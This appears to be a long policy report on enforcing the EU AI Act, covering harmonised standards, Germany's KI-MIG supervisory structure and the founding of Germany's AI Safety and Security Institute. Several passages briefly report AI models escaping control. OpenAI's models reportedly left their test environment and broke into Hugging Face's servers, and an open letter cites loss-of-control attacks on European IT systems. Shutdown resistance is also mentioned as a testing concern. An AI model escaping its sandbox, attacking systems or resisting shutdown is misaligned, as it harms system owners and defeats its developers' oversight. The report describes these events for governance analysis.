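The comparison is less encouraging in other ways. The DSA team was larger and had learned from years of competition cases. The platforms it investigated also changed more slowly. X was recognisably the same platform when the Commission fined it two years later, whereas an AI developer can release several generations of models in that time. The provider may have replaced a model with a more capable one before the Commission reaches a decision on it.

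### Cooperation or faster escalation

The main argument for starting with cooperation is that developers know far more about their models than the AI Office does. Much of what the office needs to know, such as near misses and doubts about a test, is easiest to learn in open conversation. If every disclosure led to an investigation, companies would have a reason to write less down and to interpret "serious incident" as narrowly as possible. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion and may now face a formal investigation over it, which could lead other developers to conclude that it is safer not to report.

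Cooperation also suits this field because the office would find it hard to prove that a safeguard was not "appropriate". Dialogue can improve the safeguard and takes fewer staff than a court case.

Advocates of faster escalation can cite events from the autumn of 2026. The office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information because their voluntary documents were not enough, and the RubyGems incident came to light only because outside researchers revealed it. The open letter to EU leaders in November argued that capable AI systems had attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. It called on the Commission to follow its requests with what Uuk called "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

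Lawfare argues that early dialogues could produce real commitments without years of litigation. But if they produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the office wants to avoid confrontation, and the threat of a fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover will have little effect on them.

The two approaches conflict less if the office separates investigation from punishment. Evaluating a model does not imply wrongdoing by its provider. Regular evaluations of leading models would give the office its own evidence and the experience it needs before it can order safeguards. It could then reserve its first fines for companies that conceal a reportable incident, give misleading answers or refuse access. Those breaches are easier to prove than an inadequate risk assessment, and punishing them would give companies more reason to report incidents.

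## Technical standards for high-risk AI systems

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" but gives no figures. National authorities will have the same difficulty with the word "appropriate" as the AI Office has with general-purpose models. The EU relies on harmonised standards to supply the detail before the requirements take effect in December 2027 and August 2028. The first such standard gained legal effect in October 2026, but it covers how a company organises its work, and the standards for products are still unfinished.

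### What the legal words leave open

Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for the organisations that use a system, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, the set of procedures a company follows to make sure it meets all the other requirements.

Even "accuracy" is hard to specify. If 5 per cent of job applicants are suitable, a CV-sorting program that rejects everyone classifies 95 per cent of them correctly but is useless. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) therefore defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task its developers designed it for. Statistical accuracy is only one way to measure this.

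The start-up that sells the program could instead measure what share of suitable applicants the program recommends, and what share of those it recommends are suitable. Recommending more people raises the first figure but usually lowers the second, so the start-up has to decide which matters more. It also has to decide who counts as suitable. If it uses past hiring decisions, a high score shows only that the program's recommendations match those decisions, including any biases the recruiters had.

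Robustness means that a system keeps working despite errors and inconsistencies. To test it, the start-up could change only the layout and job titles in 500 CVs and count how many applicants move up or down the ranking. A standard can specify which changes to try and how to report the result, but a rate of changed results that is acceptable for a CV-sorting program might be far too high for a medical device.

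The Commission's Joint Research Centre wants a small number of requirements that apply to all kinds of AI systems, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) objects that standards would then have to be both generic and sensitive to context, which it considers hardly feasible.

The standards are also less demanding than the Code of Practice in one respect. In the Code, "state of the art" goes beyond accepted best practice, while in the Commission's request it means what people in the field already accept as good practice, which need not include the latest research. The start-up can therefore use established tests for bias, even if researchers have just developed a better one.

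### From request to presumption of conformity

The process starts when the Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. CENELEC covers electrical engineering, and CEN covers most other fields. The current request lists ten subjects and calls for test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), whose experts draft the standards.

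DIN represents Germany in CEN, and DKE, the German electrotechnical standards organisation, represents it in CENELEC. Their experts meet in mirror committees, which follow the European drafts, prepare Germany's comments and decide how it votes. At DIN, a working group called "Foundational standards and conformity" handles quality management and risk management. A German company that considered a proposed test unworkable would normally raise the problem there.

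Once a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to public comment and vote on it. Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that this stage, called the enquiry, takes twelve weeks at European level. JTC 21 then revises the text, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the final version.

After a positive vote, a standard has no effect under the AI Act until the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission does so if its review finds that the standard accurately reflects the law. Products that follow the standard then gain the presumption of conformity. An annex to each standard lists the legal requirements it covers.

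The quality management standard, EN 18286, is the first to have completed the whole route:

| Step | Who acts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | May 2023, replaced in June 2025 |
| Draft ready for enquiry | JTC 21 | October 2025 |
| End of public comments in Germany | DIN | 20 April 2026 |
| Close of formal vote | National standards bodies | 11 June 2026 |
| Publication | CEN and CENELEC | July 2026 |
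| Citation in the Official Journal | Commission | 14 October 2026 |

The last date comes from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a company that follows EN 18286 now has a clearer way to show that it meets Article 17. The company still has to show by other means that its product is accurate or robust.

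### What the risk management standard asks for

The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, shows how much a standard can leave open. It is meant to support Article 9, and its 71 pages take a provider through a process that continues for as long as the system is in use. For the CV-sorting program, the main steps would look like this:

| Step | What the start-up does | What it has to judge |
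|---|---|---|
| Set criteria | Management adopts a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable | How large a difference between groups of applicants is tolerable |
| Identify risks | Describes the intended purpose, foreseeable misuse and ways the program could cause harm | Which groups and scenarios to examine |
| Estimate and evaluate | Combines the probability of each harm with its severity and compares the result with the criteria | How serious a lost interview is |
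| Control | Changes the program or adds safeguards, and checks that they work | How much performance to give up |
| Monitor | Collects and reviews information after the program is on the market | When a complaint shows a wider problem |

Suppose the program's purpose is to recommend applicants for interview. One foreseeable misuse is that employers reject everyone else without reading their CVs. The start-up discovers that the program marks down career breaks, which are more common among women. In a test on 1,000 women and 1,000 men with comparable qualifications, the program recommends 24 per cent of the women and 30 per cent of the men.

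Allowing for chance, the true gap is probably between 2 and 10 percentage points. If it is 6 points, 6,000 out of 100,000 such women a year would miss a recommendation they would have received at the men's rate.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the start-up's own criteria. The program just passes if it must recommend women at least 80 per cent as often as men, a rule of thumb from US employment law, but fails if the limit is 90 per cent. The published draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

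The start-up chooses a limit of 90 per cent. Article 9 puts design changes first, then other safeguards, then information for users. The start-up therefore removes the dates that reveal career breaks and retrains the program, which now recommends 27 per cent of the women and 29 per cent of the men. This meets the limit, but the share of suitable applicants it finds falls from 82 to 80 per cent. The start-up accepts the loss, warns employers against automatic rejections and records its tests and decisions in a risk management file.

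An authority could use the file to check whether the start-up had followed its own method. It would find it harder to show that a limit of 80 per cent was too low, because the standard sets no figure for comparison. Company A's risk tiers under the Code raise the same problem. However, following the standard would not protect the start-up or the employer from a claim under equality law, which applies alongside the AI Act.

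### Which standards are ready

The table combines catalogue entries from iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* and related pages with Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization*, a July 2026 overview from Luxembourg's standards body.

| Subject | Article | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | Cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | Enquiry opened on 7 May 2026; publication forecast for 30 March 2027 |
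| Cybersecurity | 15 | Enquiry opened on 7 May 2026 |
| Logging | 12 | Enquiry opened on 28 May 2026; publication forecast for 30 May 2027 |
| Data quality and bias | 10 | In development in July 2026 |
| Transparency and human oversight | 13 and 14 | In development in July 2026 |
| Accuracy of computer vision systems | 15 | In development in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | In development in July 2026 |

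Germany's public comment period on the risk management standard closed only on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. If it takes the same time to cite the risk management standard and the forecast holds, companies will have about five months to apply the cited version before the first high-risk requirements take effect.

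### Why the standards were late

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, so the drafters worked from a text that later changed. They also had few existing standards to copy. International standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 help an organisation manage its own use or development of AI, whereas the AI Act protects other people's health, safety and rights. The Commission allowed JTC 21 to build on international standards only if they were compatible with the Act's purpose.

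Smith also points to the committee, one of the largest and most diverse in European standardisation, which had to reach consensus on subjects with no established state of the art. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The Commission's new request of 23 June 2025 set a deadline of 31 August, less than ten weeks later. No draft harmonised standard for the Act had reached the enquiry stage by then. The risk management draft reached that stage nearly 15 months later than planned.

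In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC announced measures to speed up the work (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and CEN and CENELEC could skip the formal vote on a draft if its enquiry was positive. They wanted the main standards ready by the end of 2026, but those for risk management and logging are already forecast to finish later.

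The law firm CMS reports that critics, including some of the drafters, thought this shortcut would weaken the principle of consensus. Supporters replied that everyone could still comment during the enquiry. That is a real safeguard, but a trade union that disagrees with the basic approach of a 71-page draft has more influence while the experts are still writing it.

### The fallback: common specifications

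If standards are not delivered, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications through an implementing act. These create the same presumption of conformity as standards, but a provider that does not follow the specifications must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. They therefore put more pressure on companies than a voluntary standard does.

The Commission can adopt common specifications if CEN and CENELEC miss their deadline or if their standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. It must also have no reason to expect a suitable standard to be cited within a reasonable time. CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline, but publication is forecast for spring 2027, so the last condition is probably not met for risk management. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had adopted common specifications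 under the Act. Writing them would require much of the technical expertise that it had asked the standards bodies to provide.

### Who writes the standards

Large companies can pay employees to attend committee meetings for years, while a charity or a small firm may have no one to spare. After an exchange with the Commission about JTC 21's transparency rules and the backgrounds of its experts, a complaint was made to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the standard-setting process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

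Outsiders also have difficulty following the work. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes a newsletter about JTC 21, the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), but it refers readers to their national standards bodies for details because the projects are confidential.

The standards bodies also have participants from outside industry. Smith counts 17 organisations that work with JTC 21 as partners, among them trade unions, consumer groups and equality bodies. The EU finances several organisations that represent such interests in standardisation. It also funds StandICT.eu, which supports individual experts and lists a German convenor among its fellows for EN 18286. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to that standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

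These arrangements let civil society contribute, but only national bodies vote. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, for example, has an annex on consulting affected people about their fundamental rights, but the annex is "informative", meaning that it offers guidance and a company can comply with the standard without following it.

### Engineers and fundamental rights

Standards committees have long decided how strong a machine guard should be, but they have much less experience deciding how much unequal treatment a hiring program may cause. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites the Joint Research Centre's finding that no other EU product standards of this kind have to integrate fundamental rights in the same way, and that this creates new problems for the bodies that assess products.

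The risk management draft avoids one form of the problem by setting no limit for discrimination. But this leaves the decision to each provider, which has a financial interest in the answer. A common limit would be easier to enforce, but it might be too strict for one use and too lenient for another, and a technical committee would lack the democratic authority to choose it. The Commission reviews standards before citing them, which provides some political control. If a common limit became necessary, it would be better to set it in common specifications, because representatives of the member states would vote on them.

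### Access to the text

DIN sells the German version of EN 18286 from €149.80. Critics argue that people should not have to pay to read a text that determines whether a company has complied with the law. On 5 March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* that an overriding public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards. According to the legal scholar Kanevskaia in *Is it really all about the money?*, the court reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law and should be freely accessible.

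CEN and CENELEC answered that the standards were still under copyright, as Kroet reported. Sales help pay for their work, so free access would require other funding. *Uncertainty in standardisation*, by the Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium, notes that the Commission takes the ruling to cover all harmonised standards, including those based on international ones. The standards bodies interpret it more narrowly. After a further ruling, in Case C-155/24, they saw no immediate duty to publish the standards concerned in the Official Journal, according to Zacek-Gebel (2026).

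In practice, access has improved only partly. KAN's *The end of the “paywall” for standards?* reports that DIN offers 446 harmonised standards free of charge, about 12 per cent of the 3,614 that CEN and CENELEC had in early 2026. Reading a standard online is enough for a job applicant who wants to know what the start-up should have tested, but it is less useful to a small company whose engineers need to search, copy and share the text.

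### Self-assessment and notified bodies

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Who does the checking depends on the type of system:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit, education and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote identification or emotion recognition | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
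| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product specifies |

The CV-sorting start-up therefore carries out its own assessment. It checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the legal requirements and confirms that it developed the program as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the program in an EU database. No outsider has to test the program before employers start using it. A recital to the Act justifies this, at least for an initial phase, by professional certifiers' limited experience with such risks.

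Self-assessment works better with good standards because certification needs concrete, measurable criteria, as *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out in a study of facial emotion recognition. Without a standard to apply, providers of biometric systems cannot choose self-assessment and must pay for an outside assessment. Some product laws likewise let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. Under the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they keep that option only if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the high-risk requirements.

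Notified bodies are independent testing organisations that a national authority has designated. The Omnibus is meant to prevent a shortage of them by letting bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI in those products, if they meet conditions on independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products take effect. A set of codes will show which products and AI technologies each body is competent to assess.

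Germany's national accreditation body is the Deutsche Akkreditierungsstelle (DAkkS). Accreditation formally confirms that an organisation has the skills, procedures and independence to carry out particular tests. An accredited organisation becomes a notified body only after a notifying authority designates it and informs the Commission and the other member states. Article 28 of the AI Act allows a member state to have its accreditation body assess and monitor the candidates. For a testing company that knows medical devices but has little experience with AI, the harder part will be showing that its staff can judge training data and test for bias.

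## Who supervises AI in Germany

Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own products, so oversight depends heavily on the authorities that can investigate those products afterwards. In Germany, the KI-MIG names those authorities, gives them powers and sets some of the fines. It adds no duties for companies beyond those in the AI Act. It took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the EU's deadline.

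The Bundestag adopted the law on 11 June and the Bundesrat consented on 10 July (Simmons & Simmons, *The German AI Act Implementing Law*, 2026), after an attempt to send it to the mediation committee, where the two chambers negotiate changes, had failed (Pappelbaum, *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*, 2026). Commentaries on the earlier drafts are partly out of date. For example, the Bundestag's digital committee did not add the two reviews of the new structure and the non-public register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure until June (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, 2026).

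### How the KI-MIG divides supervision

BNetzA, the federal network regulator, supervises every AI system that the law does not assign to someone else. The final text in Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the federal law gazette, divides the work as follows:

| AI system | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|
| Most high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and anything not listed below | BNetzA |
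| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | The authority that already checks the product |
| AI directly connected with a regulated financial activity | Usually BaFin, the federal financial supervisor |
| AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising | State media authorities |
| High-risk AI for law enforcement, border control, courts and elections | An independent chamber at BNetzA |
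| AI that public bodies of the states and municipalities use or supply | An authority that each state names |

BNetzA also has three central tasks:

- As the contact point, it deals with the Commission and other member states, and publishes a list of the German authorities.
- As the complaints office, it accepts complaints about any breach of the AI Act, passes them to the responsible authority and tells the complainant which one that is.
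- Its coordination and competence centre, KoKIVO, lends other authorities its expertise, offers training and recommends ways to inspect AI systems.

The BSI, the federal cybersecurity office, tells the responsible authority when it suspects that a high-risk system breaches the Act's security requirements. For now, it also designates the bodies that assess biometric systems.

The independent chamber consists of BNetzA's president and two vice-presidents. It decides by majority and may not take instructions from anyone. It must report to the Bundestag every year, with the first report due by 31 March 2027. It checks whether a facial recognition system meets the AI Act's requirements, but not whether the police were entitled to use it in a particular case.

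### Why the states have their own supervisors

Germany's 16 states run the schools and most of the police. Under the constitution they have their own statehood, so the federal government concluded in the bill that a federal authority may not supervise their public bodies (Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, 2026).

Many states would have preferred to hand over their supervisory work. In March 2026 the Bundesrat called for central supervision and proposed a clause that would let states transfer their task to BNetzA by treaty. The government replied that it was examining the idea, according to the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026). The final law contains no such clause.

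Bundesnetzagentur (2026) nevertheless announced on the day the law took effect that states may delegate AI supervision to it. The KI-MIG does not explain how. A state that wants to delegate would probably need a separate legal basis, such as a treaty, and would have to overcome the government's constitutional objection. The government had rejected even a twelve-month transition in which BNetzA would have supervised state bodies.

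The states can simplify supervision in other ways. Each can name a single contact for complaints and coordination, and their authorities can run their own sandboxes. KoKIVO can advise them but cannot decide for them, because the constitution largely forbids joint administration by federal and state authorities.

### An AI credit check at a bank

Suppose a bank's AI system rejects a woman's loan application and she suspects it treated her unfairly. She can complain to BNetzA, which passes the complaint to BaFin. If she goes to BaFin directly, BaFin handles the case and sends BNetzA a copy. The data protection authority can also examine how the bank used her personal data.

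BaFin can demand documents, inspect the bank during business hours and test the system remotely through a programming interface. It can bring in outside technical specialists and consult the EU's Scientific Panel. If it finds a breach, it can order the bank to correct the system or stop using it, and the bank has to comply even while it challenges the order. Someone challenging a BNetzA order can often wait for the outcome before complying, because an appeal normally suspends an administrative order in Germany.

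The main maximum fines are:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using a banned AI practice | €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| Breaking the requirements for high-risk systems or the transparency duties | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| Failing to assess the effects on fundamental rights, to explain a decision to the person affected, or to give an authority certain documents | €50,000 |

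The AI Act sets the two higher limits on fines, and the KI-MIG adds the lowest. The bank could be fined millions of euros for using a system that broke the high-risk requirements, but at most €50,000 if it only refused to explain the system's role in the rejection. The smaller fine would hardly deter a large bank. Both duties depend on the high-risk rules, which do not apply to credit checks until December 2027. Until then, BaFin can enforce little more than the bans and the transparency duties.

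If the same bank uses AI to sort job applications, BNetzA supervises that system, because recruitment is not directly connected with lending. The Bundesrat wanted BaFin to supervise both systems, partly because it is unclear which authority is responsible for AI in a bank's internal risk management. The government answered that most cases are clear and that BaFin should not have to become an expert on recruitment. BNetzA also supervises the AI that insurance and mortgage brokers use, even when they use it for their financial business.

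### An AI tool in a state's police or schools

If a state police force uses an AI tool to judge how reliable evidence is, the authority named by that state supervises the tool. The independent chamber would supervise it at the Federal Police. Under the AI Act, the state's authority must be as independent as the chamber.

Before acting on a breach, the state authority must inform the body that oversees the police, normally the state's interior ministry, and let it comment. The authority can skip this step for most public bodies when a decision is urgent, but not for law enforcement, so a police force may be able to keep using a faulty tool while the ministry prepares its answer. The authority also has limited access to classified information and to data that could reveal the police's sources.

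Under the KI-MIG, the authority cannot fine the police or any other public body for breaking the AI Act. Simmons & Simmons question whether EU law allows this, since member states must decide under the Act "to what extent" public bodies can face fines, which may mean that some fines must be possible. Without fines, the authority has to rely on orders and on pressure from the ministry.

A company that sells the tool to the police can still face a fine. Because the company is not a public body, the chamber appears to be responsible for it. If all 16 state forces and the Federal Police used the tool, 17 authorities could examine it and reach different conclusions. The Bundesrat warned that such disagreements could delay police work.

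Supervision is divided similarly in schools, though they raise fewer questions of secrecy. If a state school uses AI to grade exams, the state's authority supervises the school and BNetzA supervises the company that sells the program. Once the high-risk rules apply, a pupil can demand an explanation of a decision based on the grade. A private training company that refuses to give one can be fined up to €50,000, but a state school cannot be fined.

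The same tax software could be assessed many times, because the states share the programming work and one state often builds a tool that all of them use. The Bundesrat asked for a rule that only the authority in the state that built the tool should assess it. The final law doesn't contain that rule either.

Federal tax authorities are a special case. BNetzA can investigate them but needs the finance ministry's agreement to enforce the Act against them. If the two do not agree by BNetzA's deadline, the ministry takes over the case and must decide impartially whether to act against authorities it oversees.

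### The sandbox and tests in real conditions

BNetzA must run at least one regulatory sandbox. The AI Act gives small companies and start-ups priority access, and the KI-MIG extends this priority to universities, research institutes and their spin-offs if the sandbox helps their applied research reach the market. The CV-sorting start-up could use the sandbox to find out which requirements apply to its program and whether its tests for bias are adequate. A data protection authority would advise on the use of personal data.

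The government's cost estimate for the sandbox covers regulatory advice but no computing power or data, according to the Bundestag bill. The Bundesrat objected that leaving these out would make it much harder to train and test systems there. It mentioned the AI Act's special permission to reuse personal data in the sandbox for certain public-interest projects, which is of little use without a secure place to process the data. The government replied that it had provided the necessary money and that states would have to pay for any sandboxes of their own.

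Companies can also test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. They submit a plan to the responsible authority, and if it does not reply within 30 days, they have permission. In its comments on the draft, the industry association KI Bundesverband welcomed this rule, which comes from the AI Act itself, as a strong signal against delays (KI Bundesverband's *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026)). But an understaffed authority could approve a risky test by failing to read the plan in time.

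For simpler questions, BNetzA runs an AI Service Desk with an online tool that gives companies a first estimate of a system's risk level. BNetzA can also advise public bodies on whether a particular system is high-risk, if the responsible ministry has agreed to cover the cost. The Bundestag asked for regular checks, using measurable indicators, on whether BNetzA's advice is useful.

### Staff and budget

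In March 2026, the government estimated how many staff federal authorities would need in addition to their existing posts. These estimates do not show how many people the authorities have since hired.

| Authority | Extra posts | Estimated yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| BNetzA | 43 | €13.5 million, falling to €12.5 million in 2029 |
| BaFin | About 20, calculated from working hours | €2.1 million for labour |
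| BSI | 13 | €2.5 million |
| ZITiS, which supports security agencies with technology | 8 | €1.5 million |
| Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 5 | €1.0 million |
| Federal data protection commissioner | 4.6 | €1.0 million |

The working hours in the bill also show how the government expected BNetzA to use its 43 posts. About 18 would go to market surveillance, including the chamber's work, about six each to complaints and to tests in real conditions, and about three to the sandbox. KoKIVO would have four people to coordinate the federal and state authorities and help them with their hardest cases, although it can also pay outside experts.

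The states bear about two-thirds of the total cost of €49 million a year. The estimate implies about 170 posts for market surveillance, or roughly 11 per state. It puts the one-off cost to the states and their municipalities at €28,000, or €1,750 per state. The Bundesrat called this figure unrealistic because many states have to build new supervisory bodies. It also complained that the deadlines for the government's survey had been too short for reliable answers. The government saw no concrete evidence that the estimate was wrong. It refused to reimburse the states because the constitution generally makes each level of government pay for its own tasks.

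In the Bundestag, the far-right AfD considered the structure bloated, while the Greens considered it too weak and under-resourced. The 43 posts at BNetzA outnumber the 36 people who worked in the AI Office's enforcement unit in July 2026, but BNetzA has to cover far more companies and uses.

### A lean structure or a fragmented one

The government mainly argues that judging the risk of AI in a product requires understanding the product. An authority that has checked medical devices for years knows what happens when one fails, and it can learn about AI from KoKIVO. Companies also keep the supervisors they know. The government considered a single authority for all AI systems but concluded that a treaty with the states would take too long. It rejected supervision by the states alone because they might interpret the Act differently.

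The Bundesrat doubted that this would save work. It wanted BNetzA to supervise AI in products too, because otherwise many state authorities would need their own AI specialists, who are scarce. Simmons & Simmons add that the KI-MIG has no binding way to settle disagreements between authorities. Under EU data protection law, the European Data Protection Board can issue binding decisions in disputes between national authorities. KoKIVO and a new committee of federal and state authorities can only encourage a common approach, and the committee's discussions of individual cases are not binding.

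The government's argument is convincing for banks and medical devices, which already have experienced supervisors. It is much weaker for the police and schools, where many states have to set up a new authority and so get neither existing expertise nor the savings of a central body. This structure exists for constitutional reasons, and only a treaty or a change to the constitution is likely to solve the problem.

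The government must review the structure within 18 months of the law taking effect, by late January 2028, and again within three years. The first review will cover less than two months of enforcement of the high-risk rules for listed uses. It can show whether the authorities cooperate and have enough staff, but it is unlikely to show whether they can make a bank correct a faulty credit check.

### Data protection and the chamber's independence

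For sensitive uses of AI such as policing and migration, the AI Act lets member states appoint either their data protection authorities or another authority that meets the same conditions of independence. The case for choosing data protection authorities is that they are already independent and have long experience protecting fundamental rights against the state.

The government saw the data protection authorities' focus on fundamental rights as a disadvantage. It argued that they had no experience of product regulation, might interpret the Act differently from BNetzA and would compete with it for the same specialists. The KI-MIG therefore gives them a supporting role. Market surveillance authorities must involve them when a case concerns data protection, but do not have to follow their view of the AI Act. The Greens wanted data protection authorities to issue binding guidelines on data protection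 questions, but the committee rejected their motion.

The Bundesrat asked the government to check whether the chamber met EU requirements and whether data protection authorities should take part, partly to avoid infringement proceedings against Germany. The Left party objected that the chamber's three members also run BNetzA. The digital ministry oversees BNetzA's other AI work, so they must follow the ministry's policy in that work but ignore it when they act as the chamber. The chamber also uses BNetzA's staff and money, and has no guaranteed budget of its own.

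The government replied that it had examined the question thoroughly and that the chamber met the requirements. It had modelled the chamber on the ruling chambers that already decide other matters at BNetzA. Employees answer only to the chamber's members while working for it. These rules protect individual decisions from open interference, but they do less to prevent a conflict of loyalty or a shortage of staff. A company that receives an order could challenge the chamber's independence in court.

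### No German authority supervises general-purpose models

The Commission, rather than any of these bodies, enforces the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models, even against a German developer such as Aleph Alpha. The KI-MIG covers only AI systems, and the Bundestag committee's list of what the German authorities enforce leaves out that chapter.

If a bank's credit check runs on a large language model from another company, BaFin can order the bank to stop using the system. BaFin cannot make the developer test the model for loss of control, or fine the developer for poor safeguards against cyberattacks. BNetzA is involved in DE-AISI, which works on the most advanced models, but the institute has no regulatory powers.

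Together with the KI-MIG, the Bundestag extended Germany's whistleblower protection law to breaches of the AI Act, including breaches of its rules for models. An employee in Germany who reports that a developer hid a dangerous test result can therefore have legal protection, even though no German authority could punish the developer under those rules.

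## Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute

The AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI) took on the job of examining the most advanced AI models in 2026, which the KI-MIG had not assigned to any German authority. It tests models and advises the federal government, but it cannot order a developer to do anything. By early December the government had not published the institute's budget, its staff number or the name of its director.

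### The Mythos debate and the founding decision

In spring 2026, Anthropic warned that its new model Claude Mythos could find vulnerabilities in operating systems, and delayed its release. The German government at first had no access to the model, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. Public debate in Germany was about possible cyberattacks on the country's financial system, as Wählisch (2026) recounts in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*. The industry association Bitkom, in *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, cited Mythos as evidence that rapid AI progress directly affects Germany's national security. It also argued that the government did not know in enough detail what the most advanced models can do.

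On 8 June the National Security Council decided to found an AI safety and security institute. Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs the council, which consists of ministers and security agency representatives. Until then, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had done this work, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

The idea predated Mythos. Germany had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to support the development of such institutes, and the think tank KIRA had been campaigning for one, as Lobbyregister's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records. Pralle, Frei and colleagues note in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (2026) that the decision came more than two years after the promise.

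A member state might want its own institute even though the AI Office already supervises the most capable models. The AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market as a whole, while each member state remains responsible for its own national security. A model that mainly endangered German power stations would concern the German government even if it had little effect on the EU market. Without its own testers, Germany depends on what institutes abroad are willing to share.

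### The first phase

The institute started work in Berlin on 31 August, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). The digital and interior ministries set it up together. For now it is a "virtual" institution, which means it uses people and equipment at two existing authorities and has no permanent legal form.

The BSI covers security, meaning protection against cyberattacks, and BNetzA covers safety, meaning preventing models from becoming dangerous to people in other ways. The BSI would therefore handle a test of whether a model can break into a bank's network, and BNetzA a test of whether it resists being shut down. Some cases involve both security and safety. When OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, they both carried out a cyberattack and escaped their developer's control.

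The institute also analyses how AI affects security, gives the government strategic advice and builds up German expertise, according to Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026). The digital ministry gave recent AI incidents and increasingly concrete risks from loss of control as reasons for the launch.

The ministry wants to expand the institute's range of subjects and its capacity in a second phase, which has no public date. The institute would then also assess the opportunities of advanced AI and pass security-relevant findings to companies and civil society.

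The location for that phase is still undecided. Saarland campaigned for Saarbrücken, which has several research institutes for AI and information security, and offered to cover the rent for a time. Bavaria wanted the institute in Munich. Pralle and colleagues favour Berlin for the second phase too, because the institute will have to brief ministries at short notice and sometimes discuss classified material.

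### Budget, staff and results so far

On 27 October, the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reported the government's answer to a parliamentary question. The government wanted to build up the institute step by step but had no concrete plans yet for its long-term organisation, staffing or funding. According to Fame Systems, the two ministries had not answered an earlier press inquiry about posts and money.

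The cost estimate for the KI-MIG provided for extra posts at BNetzA and the BSI, but these don't fill this gap. The government calculated them in March for duties under the AI Act, before it had decided to found the institute. Unless the two authorities receive further posts, anyone they assign to DE-AISI will be unavailable for their other work.

The institute's known activity consists mainly of talks. Its staff have exchanged technical information with the AI Office and with partner institutions in France and the United Kingdom, according to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026). There was no public sign of a completed model evaluation by early December. That is not surprising after three months, but it means nobody can yet judge the quality of the institute's work.

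### Why it has no regulatory powers

When a developer lets a government test an unreleased model, the testers may find something that a regulator could use against the company. An institute that cannot impose fines or order changes is easier to trust, so a developer may show it models that it would otherwise keep to itself, or versions without the usual safeguards. The government could then learn of a dangerous ability before the model's release, in time to warn potential victims. The AI Office can compel access, but it is disputed how far the AI Act covers models still in internal testing.

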